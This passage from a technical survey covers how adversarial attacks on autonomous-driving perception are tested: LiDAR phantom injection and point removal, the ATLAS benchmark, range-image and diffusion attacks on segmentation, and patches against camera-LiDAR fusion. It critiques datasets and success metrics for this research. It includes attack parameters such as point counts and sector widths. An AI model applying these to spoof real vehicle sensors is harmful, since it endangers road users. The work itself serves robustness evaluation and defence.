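| KITTI detection | 64 beams | 7,481 training and 7,518 test scans | Boxes in the camera's view | Detection: *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Jin and colleagues |
| KITTI scene flow | None directly; points rebuilt from image annotations | 200 training and 200 test scenes | Motion of background and vehicles | Scene flow: *Attack on Scene Flow using Point Clouds* |
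| SemanticKITTI | 64 beams | 23,201 training and 20,351 test scans | 28 point classes, full circle | Segmentation: *LiDAR-SHIELD* |
| SemanticPOSS | 40 beams | 2,988 scans | 14 point classes | Segmentation: *LiDAR-SHIELD* |
| nuScenes | 32 beams | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds | Boxes in 23 classes, twice a second | Detection: Chandorkar and colleagues |
| Waymo Open | 64 beams | 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds | Boxes with lasting identities, ten times a second | Detection: Zhang and colleagues |
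| Argoverse 2 | Two with 32 beams | 700 training and 150 validation scenes | Boxes and tracks | No example listed |
| FlyingThings3D | None; rendered | 21,818 training and 4,248 test frames | Depth and motion of pixels | Scene flow: *Attack on Scene Flow using Point Clouds* |
| CARLA simulator | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the user | Exact, from the simulator | Detection: *LiDAR-SHIELD* |

The last column gives only examples, so the blank beside Argoverse 2 is not evidence that nobody has attacked a network on it. The name Argoverse 2 also refers to more than one collection. *Trajectory Mamba* (2025) uses the one for trajectory prediction, which has 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds each, while the table lists the one with 850 LiDAR scenes.

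The same label can also mean different things in different datasets. Li and colleagues note that the "bicycle" label excludes the rider in nuScenes but includes them in Waymo. An attack that hides "bicycles" therefore has to hide a larger object in Waymo.

### Benchmarks of natural corruption

Zhang and colleagues note that KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C mainly test natural corruptions of the original datasets. Robo3D also covers natural corruptions, for both detectors and segmentation networks. These benchmarks are useful for comparing networks under bad conditions, but a network that does well on them can still fail against an attacker who searches for the worst case.

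Random and adversarial shifts can have very different effects even when the points can move equally far. Random shifts of up to 10 cm along the beams barely affected the detectors that Jin and colleagues tested on KITTI. When *LiDAR-SHIELD* used PGD to choose the shifts, with the same limit, PointPillars kept only 10.6% of its clean mAP. PGD could also move points in any direction, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

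A network might cope with losing far more than 3% of its points at random and still have no defence against an attacker who empties a 10° sector of the scan. That sector is one thirty-sixth of the circle, so it holds about 3% of the points if they are spread evenly. Losing 3% at random would barely thin out a car, but the emptied sector could contain the whole car ahead.

White-box attacks are also hard to turn into a fixed benchmark, because running a different network on scans optimised against the original one tests only whether the attack transfers. Zhang and colleagues could build fixed versions of Waymo scenes for ATLAS because the spoofing they simulate doesn't depend on the detector.

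### Splits, small subsets and single frames

Two results on the same dataset may come from different scans. Behley and colleagues use SemanticKITTI's sequences 00 to 10 for training, except 08, which is for validation, and 11 to 21 for testing. They withhold the test labels and limit how often anyone can submit predictions. Adversarial testers normally need labels to compute the loss and measure the attack's effect, so sequence 08 is the practical choice.

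*LiDAR-SHIELD* instead lists 00 to 04 for training, 05 for validation and 06 to 08 for testing. It also calls its networks "pretrained" without stating which sequences they were trained on. If the weights came from the standard split, the networks were trained on two of the test sequences, 06 and 07, and their clean scores are probably inflated. If the networks were retrained on 00 to 04, they had half the usual number of training sequences. Either way, the clean mean IoU of 64.7% for LENet, one of the networks, isn't comparable with a standard result, and neither is its drop under attack.

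*LiDAR-SHIELD* tests on sequence 2 of SemanticPOSS, which is probably the usual test split under a different number. Pan and colleagues test on part 3 of six, as does the later *Meta-RangeSeg* (2022), but *LiDAR-SHIELD* numbers the sequences from zero. A test report should give file names or scan identifiers to avoid this ambiguity.

The number of scans can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. Pan and colleagues recorded all of SemanticPOSS in about five minutes, so its test part of roughly 500 scans covers less than a minute of driving. Neighbouring scans show mostly the same people and cars from almost the same place. ATLAS is much larger, with over 460,000 point clouds, but these are twelve versions of 195 drives. A confidence interval should treat each drive as one unit, because treating every scan as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

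Small tests are particularly weak evidence that an attack fails. The white-box attack that Sun and colleagues transferred to PointPillars failed in all 20 trials. If the trials were independent, an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Single frames can't show whether a false car lasts long enough to be accepted by a tracker and make the vehicle brake. Testing this requires labels frequent enough to follow the car. nuScenes provides about four labelled scans in two seconds, and Waymo provides about twenty.

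### Which to use for a new test

For detection, KITTI makes it easiest to compare a new attack with older ones, but its labels cover too little of the scene and too little time to test sustained spoofing. Waymo is better for testing sustained spoofing, and ATLAS provides results to compare with. nuScenes records the weather and time of day, so a tester can report results for wet or dark scenes separately. However, Waymo has about five times as many points per scan as nuScenes, according to *Scalable Scene Flow from Point Clouds in the Real World* (2021), so the same number of false points changes a nuScenes scan more. A tester who uses both datasets should report the share of points changed as well as the count.

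For segmentation, SemanticKITTI's sequence 08 is best for comparison with other work, but it is a poor choice for testing attacks on pedestrians if the network hardly recognises them before the attack. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, PointNet++ had an IoU of only 0.007 for people on SemanticKITTI, so an attack had almost no room to lower it. The IoU was 0.208 on SemanticPOSS, but that dataset is small and comes from one campus.

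The case for using a dataset other than KITTI is clearest for scene flow. Waymo, nuScenes and Argoverse 2 all provide real LiDAR scans, and researchers can derive each point's motion from the labelled boxes. These labels treat every object as rigid, so they miss the swing of a pedestrian's arms, but the datasets do include pedestrians. Reproducing the existing attack still requires KITTI and FlyingThings3D. None of the points in FlyingThings3D are static, compared with 85 to 100% in the real scans that Chodosh and colleagues examined.

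The network should work well on the chosen dataset before the attack. Pan and colleagues found that the mean IoU of PointNet++ trained on SemanticKITTI fell from 0.304 on that dataset to 0.127 on SemanticPOSS. Scene flow networks can transfer better between datasets. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on Waymo had a normalised error of 0.199 on moving objects in Argoverse 2, almost the same as the 0.192 of a network trained on Argoverse 2 itself. Training on nuScenes raised the error to 0.357.

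CARLA is the only option in the table that allows a closed-loop test, because a recorded drive continues in the same way whatever the network outputs. *LiDAR-SHIELD* instead recorded 3,000 frames in one simulated town, or five minutes at ten frames a second, and attacked the recording. *BEVWorld* (2024), a driving simulator based on a neural network, collected three million CARLA frames from eight towns in 14 kinds of weather, with half as many LiDAR beams as *LiDAR-SHIELD*. Naming CARLA therefore doesn't specify the data, so a tester has to publish the scans or the exact settings. Simulated scans may also be too clean, so an attack that works in CARLA should also be tried on real scans. Behley and colleagues note that point clouds from another synthetic dataset, Virtual KITTI, lack the reflections and stray points of a real rotating LiDAR.

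## Testing object detection

Researchers have attacked object detection more than any other driving task. In 2020, Sun and colleagues asked why 60 false points were enough to make a detector report a car, when a real car five to eight metres ahead returns about 2,000 points in KITTI. Real cars also return few points when they are far away or partly hidden, so the researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones, and moved each car's points to an open spot just in front of the vehicle. All three detectors still reported every car, almost always with nearly the same confidence as before. A real car six metres away can't return so few points unless something blocks the beams, but the detectors had learned to recognise partial cars without checking for an obstruction.

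Their two defences, CARLO and SVF, add this physical check. CARLO divides a predicted box into 25 cm cells and measures how many of them the beams passed straight through. This takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, so CARLO first runs a faster test, which counts the points behind the box, and uses the slow one only for unclear cases. SVF first scores every point in the sensor's own view and then passes the scores to an ordinary detector. With PointPillars, SVF lowered average precision for cars at moderate difficulty from 76.9 to 74.1.

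Sun and colleagues accepted that an attacker who could inject around 1,500 points might produce something no detector could distinguish from a real car. By 2023, published laser attacks could inject more points than that, so the low success rates against CARLO and SVF are weak evidence of how current attackers would perform.

### How ATLAS builds its attacks

ATLAS, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, assumes a stronger attacker and tests newer detectors. To make its phantom cars, Zhang and colleagues cut the points of labelled vehicles out of Waymo scans, keeping the gaps and brightness values. They turn one of these traces by up to about 11° and set it on the ground 15 to 20 metres ahead, at most three metres to either side. Easy phantoms use 100 to 200 points, medium ones 300 to 500 and hard ones 500 to 1,000. They then use ray casting to remove the points that would be hidden.

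In half of the injection tests, the phantom keeps the same position relative to the vehicle, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the other half, it stays at a fixed place on the road, so the vehicle approaches it and is 15 to 20 metres away in the last attacked scan. Three sizes and two kinds of movement make six injection sets.

Six more sets simulate the removal of points. Zhang and colleagues choose a real vehicle, follow it from scan to scan and aim a sector at its centre. The sector is 16° high and between 10° and 60° wide. For each scan, they decide at random whether the simulated equipment fires. If it does, points in the sector disappear at the rates that Sato and colleagues measured.

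Each drive alternates between 32 clean scans and 32 attacked ones (3.2 seconds of each), which is long enough to fill the memory of all nine detectors tested. Five detectors use a single scan, and one of these, LoGoNet, also uses camera images. The other four combine 4 to 32 scans. PTT has the longest history, but it stores only its predicted boxes from earlier scans, not the points.

An injection succeeds if any predicted box overlaps the phantom's box with an IoU of at least 0.7. A removal succeeds if no predicted box overlaps the target's box by that much.

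### Phantoms that barely change mAP

The table shows results for hard phantoms at a fixed place on the road and for two of the removal widths. The mAP figures are for L2, the harder of Waymo's two difficulty levels.

| Detector | Scans used | Clean mAP | mAP with phantoms | Phantoms detected (%) | Targets missed, 20° removal (%) | Targets missed, 60° removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 32 | 100 | 77 |
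| LoGoNet | 1, plus camera | 68.6 | 67.9 | 37 | 100 | 68 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 33 | 99 | 74 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 34 | 100 | 73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 71.8 | 37 | 100 | 71 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 45 | 94 | 59 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 46 | 100 | 53 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 54 | 99 | 54 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 50 | 99 | 50 |

CenterPoint's mAP falls by only half a point, yet it detects 32% of the phantom cars. MSF-8f loses 0.3 points and detects 54% of them. PTT's mAP doesn't change, although it detects half of them.

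Waymo has about 12 million labelled boxes in some 230,000 scans, or around 50 per scan. ATLAS adds one phantom to about half of the scans. If CenterPoint detects 32% of the phantoms, that makes roughly 0.16 false boxes per scan, compared with about 50 real objects. An average over all those objects therefore hardly changes, even though a single false car in its path could make the vehicle brake.

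mAP can even put attacks in the wrong order. When the phantom moves along with the vehicle, CenterPoint scores 65.1, slightly lower than in the table, but it detects only 10% of the phantoms. A phantom that never gets further away than 20 metres may simply hide more real objects behind it.

A tester therefore has to count the phantoms directly and record the detector's confidence in them. Raising the confidence threshold would not filter them all out, because for most detectors at least a fifth of the detected phantoms had a confidence above 0.7. PHiM was an exception, with most scores below 0.4 when the phantom moved with the vehicle.

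### Removal and the reversed ranking

The 20° sector loses all its points whenever the equipment fires, and the detectors miss almost every target in it. Wider sectors keep a few points, which some detectors can use. PTT missed 99% of the targets at 20°, 79% at 30°, where 1% of the points remain, and 50% at 60°, where 10% remain. CenterPoint missed 77% at 60°.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the detectors' performance scan by scan. With a 40° sector, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of targets in the first attacked scan and about 90% once all four scans in its memory were attacked. In the first clean scan afterwards, it missed only 15%. They conclude that these detectors rely mostly on the current scan. Earlier scans still matter, though, because having three clean ones in memory reduced the misses from about 90% to 47%.

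The main finding was that detectors with better scores on clean data resisted removal attacks better but were easier to fool with phantoms. The nine detectors' rankings on the two kinds of attack were nearly opposite (*R*² = 0.87).

In the table, the number of scans appears to matter more than the clean score. DSVT, which uses one scan, is almost as accurate as MSF-8f, but it detected 37% of the phantoms while MSF-8f detected 54%. CenterPoint-4f, which uses four scans, is much less accurate than DSVT, but it detected more phantoms (45%) and missed fewer hidden cars. However, the four multi-scan detectors are not independent examples, because MSF-4f, MSF-8f and PTT all start from boxes proposed by CenterPoint-4f.

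The IoU threshold could explain part of the pattern too. If two detectors report the same phantom but only one places its box precisely enough to reach an IoU of 0.7, only that one counts as fooled. Under removal, the same precision helps that detector keep a box above the threshold and look robust. Zhang and colleagues give success rates only at 0.7, so we can't tell from their results whether the pattern comes from this effect or from a real difference in what the detectors classify as a car. Repeating the count at 0.3 and 0.5 would be an easy way to find out.

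### Does pasting objects into training scenes cause the weakness?

Many LiDAR detectors are trained with software that copies the points of labelled cars from one scan and pastes them into another, so that the network sees more examples. This practice, called ground-truth sampling, often ignores what the pasted car should hide or what should hide it. The result looks much like an injection attack, except that the pasted car is labelled as real. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to this practice.

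The evidence is indirect. It comes from latent occupancy tracking (LOT), a module added to PHiM, which processes a scan one sector at a time. LOT predicts which cells should be occupied, averages the prediction with what the sensor recorded, and discards cells that score too low. Despite its name, LOT learned to predict from neighbouring sectors of the same scan, not from earlier scans.

With LOT, removal success fell in all six settings, by an average of two percentage points. Injection success rose in five of the six, and the average across all six rose by 2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that because the module works within one scan, errors building up over time can't have caused the extra phantoms, which leaves their other explanation, pasting.

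The small changes at an IoU threshold of 0.7 might also come from more accurate boxes. LOT raised PHiM's clean mAP from 49.0 to 54.3 in this trial, which used a twentieth of the training data. None of the experiments, including those in the appendices, compares the same detector trained with and without pasted objects.

Sun and colleagues came closest to testing whether training data causes the problem, though they tried the reverse, inserting spoofed points into the KITTI training scans to teach the detectors to reject them. Their attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. Both detectors also lost more than 10% of their performance on hard cases, many of which are real cars that are partly hidden. Training data can therefore change how easily a detector accepts false points, but these results don't show that ordinary pasting caused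 the problem.

Six years before ATLAS, they had also noticed that their attack worked better as a detector's accuracy improved during training. That fits the pasting theory, but it also fits the simpler theory that any detector that gets better at finding cars from a few points will also accept a few false points.

Someone could test this claim by training one detector three times: without pasting, with ordinary pasting, and with pasting that accounts for occlusion. The claim would have direct support if the phantoms fooled the first and third versions less than the second, while clean accuracy stayed similar across all three.

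### White-box attacks on old and new detectors

Chandorkar and colleagues tested whether newer detectors are more robust to attacks on the point cloud itself. They compared two voxel detectors, CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D, with two pillar detectors, PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt, on nuScenes and Waymo. Three of their five attacks add, move or remove points to lower the detector's confidence. The fourth disrupts the features inside the network, and the fifth is LiDAttack, the black-box genetic search. The table gives the share of average precision for cars that each detector lost on nuScenes.

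| Detector | Type | Adding points (%) | Moving points (%) | Removing points (%) | Disrupting features (%) | LiDAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Voxel | 3.9 | 65.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 | −0.1 |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxel, newer | 7.8 | 38.9 | 20.6 | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| PointPillars | Pillar | 85.4 | 10.0 | 25.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PillarNeSt | Pillar, newer | 32.2 | 20.2 | 24.6 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

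The voxel detectors lost the most precision when points were moved, and the pillar detectors when points were added. Moving points separated the two types even more on Waymo, where the voxel detectors lost 91.0% and 88.5% of their precision for cars and the pillar detectors lost 9.4% and 18.6%. Precision usually fell more for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than for cars. On nuScenes, CenterPoint lost 85.8% of its precision for this group when points were moved.

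Objects within 20 metres of the vehicle have more points and were harder to attack in most cases, but attacks that moved points worked about equally well at all distances. When a detector still found an object under attack, it often got the object's direction wrong, which can cause errors in the software that predicts where a car will go next.

Chandorkar and colleagues' results are mixed, though they conclude that recent detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors. PillarNeSt lost much less performance than PointPillars when the attack added points, but twice as much when the attack moved points. Against moved points, FocalFormer3D improved on CenterPoint on nuScenes but hardly at all on Waymo.

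This is compatible with ATLAS, where most of the resistance to removal came from combining scans. Among the single-scan detectors, DSVT missed 71% of the targets behind a 60° sector and the older CenterPoint missed 77%, a small difference given how much better DSVT scores on clean data. Neither study gives reason to assume that a newer detector is safer.

*LiDAR-SHIELD* complicates the comparison between voxels and pillars. It attacked the voxel detector SECOND and the pillar detector PointPillars on KITTI and in the CARLA simulator. Its figures give the share of clean mAP that the detector kept under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

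| Dataset | Detector | Points moved up to 5 cm (%) | Up to 10 cm (%) | 1.5% of points removed (%) | 300 points added, 0.3 m limit (%) | 0.5 m limit (%) | 0.7 m limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | SECOND | 90.9 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 71.7 | 65.3 | 71.1 |
| KITTI | PointPillars | 33.0 | 10.6 | 57.4 | 87.9 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| CARLA | SECOND | 89.1 | 73.2 | 85.3 | 87.7 | 78.5 | 77.2 |
| CARLA | PointPillars | 22.8 | 3.5 | 80.0 | 95.9 | 93.9 | 89.7 |

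In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, the pillar detector's performance collapsed when points were moved and held up better when points were added, the reverse of the pattern Chandorkar and colleagues found. The two studies used different attacks, limits, datasets and voxel detectors. Chandorkar and colleagues also expected added points to hurt pillar detectors and moved points to hurt voxel detectors, and they chose their attacks so that at least one would exploit each detector's design. Knowing whether a detector uses voxels or pillars is therefore not enough to decide which attacks to skip.

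The studies also disagree about how much LiDAttack degrades detection. Chandorkar and colleagues measured losses that were mostly below 2.6% and concluded that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, a version that added 20 points near each target and used up to 1,000 queries reduced SECOND's mAP on KITTI from 70.4 to 52.5. The removal attacks in ATLAS are also black-box and hid almost every target at 20°, so Chandorkar and colleagues' conclusion doesn't extend to black-box attacks in general.

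The last columns of the table show that an attack search can miss stronger attacks. On KITTI, SECOND kept 65.3% of its mAP when the false points could move up to 50 cm, and 71.1% when they could move up to 70 cm. The wider limit allows every move the narrower one does, so the search at 70 cm must have missed attacks at least as strong as the one found at 50 cm. *LiDAR-SHIELD* suggests that the larger limit let points drift away from where they did the most damage. Whatever the cause, 71.1% overstates SECOND's robustness at that limit. A tester who sees such a reversal should rerun the attack with more steps or several starting points.

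### What counts as a successful attack

Success rates from these studies are hard to compare because each study defines success differently. Sun and colleagues count a phantom as a success if the detector reports a vehicle at the target location with enough confidence, while ATLAS also requires an IoU of 0.7. For attacks that hide objects, Chandorkar and colleagues exclude objects the detector already missed on the clean scan. They count an attack as successful if the detector assigns the object the wrong class, or the right class with a confidence below 0.15.

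Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, a study of camera-only detectors, use a third rule:

$$\text{success rate} = 1 - \frac{N_{adv}}{N_{init}}$$

where *N*_init is the number of vehicles detected with a harmless object in the scene and *N*_adv is the number detected with the adversarial one. They report it at several IoU thresholds.

Suppose an attacker tries to hide 200 cars. On clean scans, the detector finds 160 of them, all with well-placed boxes, and misses 40. Under attack, those 40 are still missing. Of the other 160:

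- 60 no longer get a box.
- 30 keep a confident box, but it shifts, so its IoU falls to 0.6.
- 10 keep a well-placed box, but with a confidence of only 0.1.
- 60 are unaffected.

If *N*_init is 160, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Successes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS: no box with an IoU of at least 0.7 | 130 | 200 | 65% |
| Chandorkar and colleagues: wrong class or low confidence, clean misses excluded | 70 | 160 | 44% |
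| *SABER*, with an IoU threshold of 0.7 | 90 | 160 | 56% |
| *SABER*, with an IoU threshold of 0.5 | 60 | 160 | 38% |

The same outputs produce figures from 38% to 65%. The ATLAS rule would give 20% even without an attack, because it counts the 40 cars that the detector never found. This inflation is greater for weak detectors, so the rule can make a better detector look more robust than it is.

The scan-by-scan results in ATLAS suggest a modest effect, at least for the detectors that combine scans. In the first clean scan after a 40° removal attack, CenterPoint-4f missed about 15% of the targets and PTT about 10%. Ordinary misses are probably no more common. There are no comparable figures for the single-scan detectors.

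Chandorkar and colleagues report that results under their rule and the standard one differ by at most two percentage points on Waymo. This comparison probably covers only the confidence rule. If a detector misses 30% of objects on clean data and an attack hides half of the rest, counting the clean misses as successes raises the attack's success rate from 50% to 65%.

For phantoms, a strict IoU threshold instead makes the attack look weaker. If a detector draws confident boxes around 70 of 100 phantoms but only 30 reach an IoU of 0.7, ATLAS would report 30%. The other 40 boxes would still be in the vehicle's way. A useful report gives the raw counts, the clean misses and the results at two or more thresholds, so readers can apply whichever rule they need.

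### Adding a camera

Adding a camera did not reliably defend LoGoNet against LiDAR attacks in the ATLAS tests, although a laser can create a car in the point cloud but not in a photograph. With clean camera images throughout, LoGoNet detected 37% of the hard fixed-position phantoms, slightly more than the LiDAR-only CenterPoint. It also missed practically every car behind a 20° removal sector, even though the cars were still in the images. Zhang and colleagues point out that LoGoNet mainly uses the images to enrich its LiDAR features. It has no separate step to check whether the two sensors agree.

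Earlier tests had found the same weakness. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) made a fusion detector miss a car by adding a limited number of LiDAR points above it, without changing the camera image.

An attacker can also choose the camera. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, used altered images to make objects disappear or to create false ones, although the LiDAR data was intact. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, extended this to printable patches and six newer fusion detectors on nuScenes. Their method first finds out which parts of an image matter. It mixes the image *x* with an adversarial pattern *p* through a mask *M*:

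$$x' = x\odot(1-M) + p\odot M, \qquad \min_{p,M}\; L_{adv}(x') + \lambda L_{mask}(M)$$

The first loss falls as the detector's scores fall, and the second keeps the mask small. Changes to the image do the most damage where the mask stays strong. These areas lie mostly on the objects for some detectors but cover the whole scene, including the road, for others.

That difference determines where a patch works. Patches attached to the target worked on all the detectors and lowered the target's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. On two of the fusion detectors, a patch on the background hid nearby objects, and mAP fell from 0.824 to 0.353. In one scene, a patch on the road disrupted the fusion detector BEVFusion-PKU but did not affect another, DeepInteraction. Testing only one patch position could therefore fail to show that a detector is vulnerable.

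Other attacks use one object to mislead the camera and LiDAR at once. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) placed an object with an optimised shape and texture on a car's roof in KITTI scenes. Both detectors that fuse the sensors and detectors that process them one after the other missed the car more than half the time. The object's effect on the image contributed more to these misses than its effect on the point cloud.

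In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed only the shape of ordinary objects such as a traffic cone. This alters both the LiDAR points and the camera pixels, so the attacker doesn't have to synchronise separate attacks on the two sensors. They simulated both sensors in a way that let them compute gradients, and used the gradients to optimise the shape against the fusion software in two open driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time with three types of object, each tested in 100 KITTI scenes. Objects built for one system's fusion method fooled another about 75% of the time.

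A LiDAR on a real vehicle failed to detect one of the 3D-printed objects in 107 of 108 frames, but the frames are not independent trials, and this test used only the LiDAR. The physical test with both sensors used a miniature set-up, where the object escaped detection by both in 85 to 90% of 20 random positions. This miniature test is good evidence that the attack still works when the object is printed, but weaker evidence that it would work with a full-sized object on a road.

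Adding radar doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Guesmi and Shafique describe a single passive object that fooled LiDAR, camera and radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-radar systems for detection and depth estimation. Moderate changes to the camera image caused severe errors, while changes to the radar data had much less effect. This may be because the systems hardly use their radar, rather than because they process it robustly. If so, they would have little to fall back on when the camera fails. Switching off each sensor in turn, before any attack, shows how much a system depends on it.

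### Pedestrians and camera-only detectors

ATLAS creates and hides only vehicles. *OBJVanish* (2025) instead alters 3D models of pedestrians, some of them combined with objects, and places them in CARLA scenes to find out which features make LiDAR detectors miss them. This approach is appealing because the attacker needs neither spoofing equipment nor access to the sensor data.

Some vehicles have no LiDAR and estimate 3D boxes from several cameras. Li, Xiang and colleagues tested three such detectors on nuScenes by placing a cylinder, two metres tall before optimisation, next to vehicles in the images. Even a harmless object would hide part of a car, so they first measured the effect of a plain grey cylinder. BEVDet's mAP fell from 0.309 to 0.275 with the grey cylinder and to 0.160 with the adversarial one. The presence of an object therefore accounted for about a fifth of the total loss.

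At an IoU threshold of 0.3, the success rate against another detector, BEVFormer, was 40.5% when the simulation ignored objects in front of the cylinder and 24.5% when those objects could hide it.

The cylinder's position also matters. The main tests put it 10 cm from a corner of the target vehicle. A single cylinder placed at random 7 to 27 metres from the cameras, and always visible, lowered BEVDet's mAP only from 0.300 to 0.243. With ten cylinders, mAP fell from 0.215 to 0.034, but ten cylinders around one car would be conspicuous. In a small physical trial, a cylinder with an adversarial texture shifted one predicted box and created one false car.

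## Testing semantic segmentation

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every point, so under attack it may label a car's points as road or vegetation, whereas a detector that misses the car outputs no box for it. An autonomous vehicle may also use the segmentation labels to decide where it can drive, so an attacker can target the road surface as well as the objects on it.

The usual score is mean IoU. For each class *c*, the tester counts the points that the network labels correctly (*TP*), the points it wrongly assigns to the class (*FP*) and the points of the class that it misses (*FN*). With *C* classes,

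$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FP_c+FN_c}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\text{IoU}_c$$

Mean IoU gives every class the same weight, however few lidar points the class has. SemanticKITTI scores 19 classes, so if an attack lowers the IoU for people from 76.5% to zero and affects nothing else, the mean falls by only about four percentage points.

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Mahima, Perera and colleagues (2023) deleted the most influential points from scans. When they scored only the remaining points, four of their six networks did about as well as before. So they counted every deleted point as an error; otherwise, an attack could erase a whole car without lowering the score.

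### Attacks on the range image

*LiDAR-SHIELD* attacks three networks that read range images: LENet, CENet and FIDNet. If *Y* is the range image, *Z* the correct labels and *f* the network, the attacker looks for a change Δ that solves

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L_{seg}\big(f(Y+\Delta),\,Z\big)$$

ε limits the change to any single value in the image when *p* = ∞, and the square root of the summed squared changes when *p* = 2. The table gives LENet's mean IoU under PGD with 40 steps.

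| Dataset | Clean (%) | *p* = 2, ε = 3 | ε = 6 | ε = 9 | *p* = ∞, ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI | 64.7 | 50.1 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 43.9 | 38.3 | 34.7 |
| SemanticPOSS | 52.7 | 39.8 | 36.5 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 29.1 | 28.8 |

The three networks hardly differed in robustness. On SemanticKITTI, with *p* = 2 and ε = 6, all three kept about 72% of their clean score. For example, CENet fell from 61.7% to 44.3% and FIDNet from 60.8% to 44.1%.

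Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced LENet's mean IoU on SemanticKITTI to 19.5% with *p* = ∞, ε = 0.3 and 1,000 queries, about half its score under PGD with the same limit. The PGD scores in the table therefore overstate LENet's robustness. PGD may have missed stronger perturbations because its step size was ε/40, which lets a value reach the limit only if all 40 steps move it in the same direction. A tester should repeat PGD with larger steps.

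The size of these changes is also unclear. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) lists the same LENet scores on SemanticKITTI as *LiDAR-SHIELD* for ε = 3, 6 and 9, so the two papers are not independent evidence. But its formula applies the limit to each pixel separately, while the formula in *LiDAR-SHIELD* applies it to the whole image. A SemanticKITTI range image has 64 × 1,024 pixels, so at ε = 6 a whole-image limit allows an evenly spread change of 0.023 per pixel, while a per-pixel limit allows every pixel to change by 6. Neither paper gives a unit, but if the values are in metres, these changes would be 2.3 cm and 6 metres.

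### Changes that no LiDAR could record

The main weakness of this evidence is that an altered range image may not correspond to any possible scan. The attack can assign a distance to a pixel where the sensor received no echo, or make the distances of neighbouring pixels jump back and forth where there is no surface. Even if every pixel is plausible by itself, an attacker would have to control tens of thousands of returns separately, which no published spoofing attack comes close to doing.

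Gkillas and colleagues compared attacking the range image directly with moving the 3D points and then projecting them into the image. On SemanticPOSS, the 3D attack lowered LENet's mean IoU by 16% and the direct attack lowered it by 31%. They attribute the gap to rounding during projection, which weakens the 3D attack. But some of the gap may come from pixel changes in the direct attack that no moved point could produce. A tester could check this by turning the attacked image back into points, discarding the inconsistent ones, projecting the rest again and rerunning the network.

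Changes that respect the sensor's geometry can still seriously impair a detector. In *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2023) moved points only along their beams, by up to 30 cm, so that nothing hidden came into view. They learned one set of shifts for the whole dataset instead of optimising each scan. These shifts made the detector PointPillars miss 63.4% of the cars in KITTI. They also used the method against Cylinder3D, a voxel segmentation network, to create harder training examples. Training on scans with shifted cars raised its IoU for cars in unfamiliar Waymo scans from 72.1% to 82.4%. This shows that the network coped better with a new dataset, but not that it resists attacks.

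### Generating a whole scene

Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, generate a new range image instead of altering a recorded one. They use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Theirs starts from a SemanticKITTI label map, which specifies the class of each pixel, and takes 50 steps. During the second half, the attack adds a nudge after each step:

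$$z_{t-1} = \hat z_{t-1} + s\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}$$

Here *ẑ* is the model's internal representation of the scene after an ordinary step, *g* is the direction that most increases the segmentation loss, and *s* sets the strength of each nudge in that direction. Starting from the same noise without the nudges produces a clean version for comparison.

Bouras and colleagues generated 1,024 scenes using CENet's gradients and also tested them on another network, RangeNet++. For comparison, they applied SegPGD, a version of PGD for segmentation, to the clean generated images. FRID measures how far a set of images is from real scans, so lower is better.

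| Attack | Drop in CENet's mean IoU (%) | Drop in RangeNet++'s mean IoU (%) | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 106.9 |
| Diffusion, *s* = 3 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 98.6 |
| Diffusion, *s* = 6 | 46.8 | 40.1 | 108.6 |
| Diffusion, *s* = 10 | 64.2 | 58.4 | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.004 | 53.3 | 21.7 | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.016 | 91.6 | 60.0 | 107.8 |

They emphasise that the diffusion attack at *s* = 6 transfers better than SegPGD at ε = 0.004 and is similarly realistic. However, SegPGD at ε = 0.016 damaged both networks more than the strongest diffusion attack did, and its FRID was much better.

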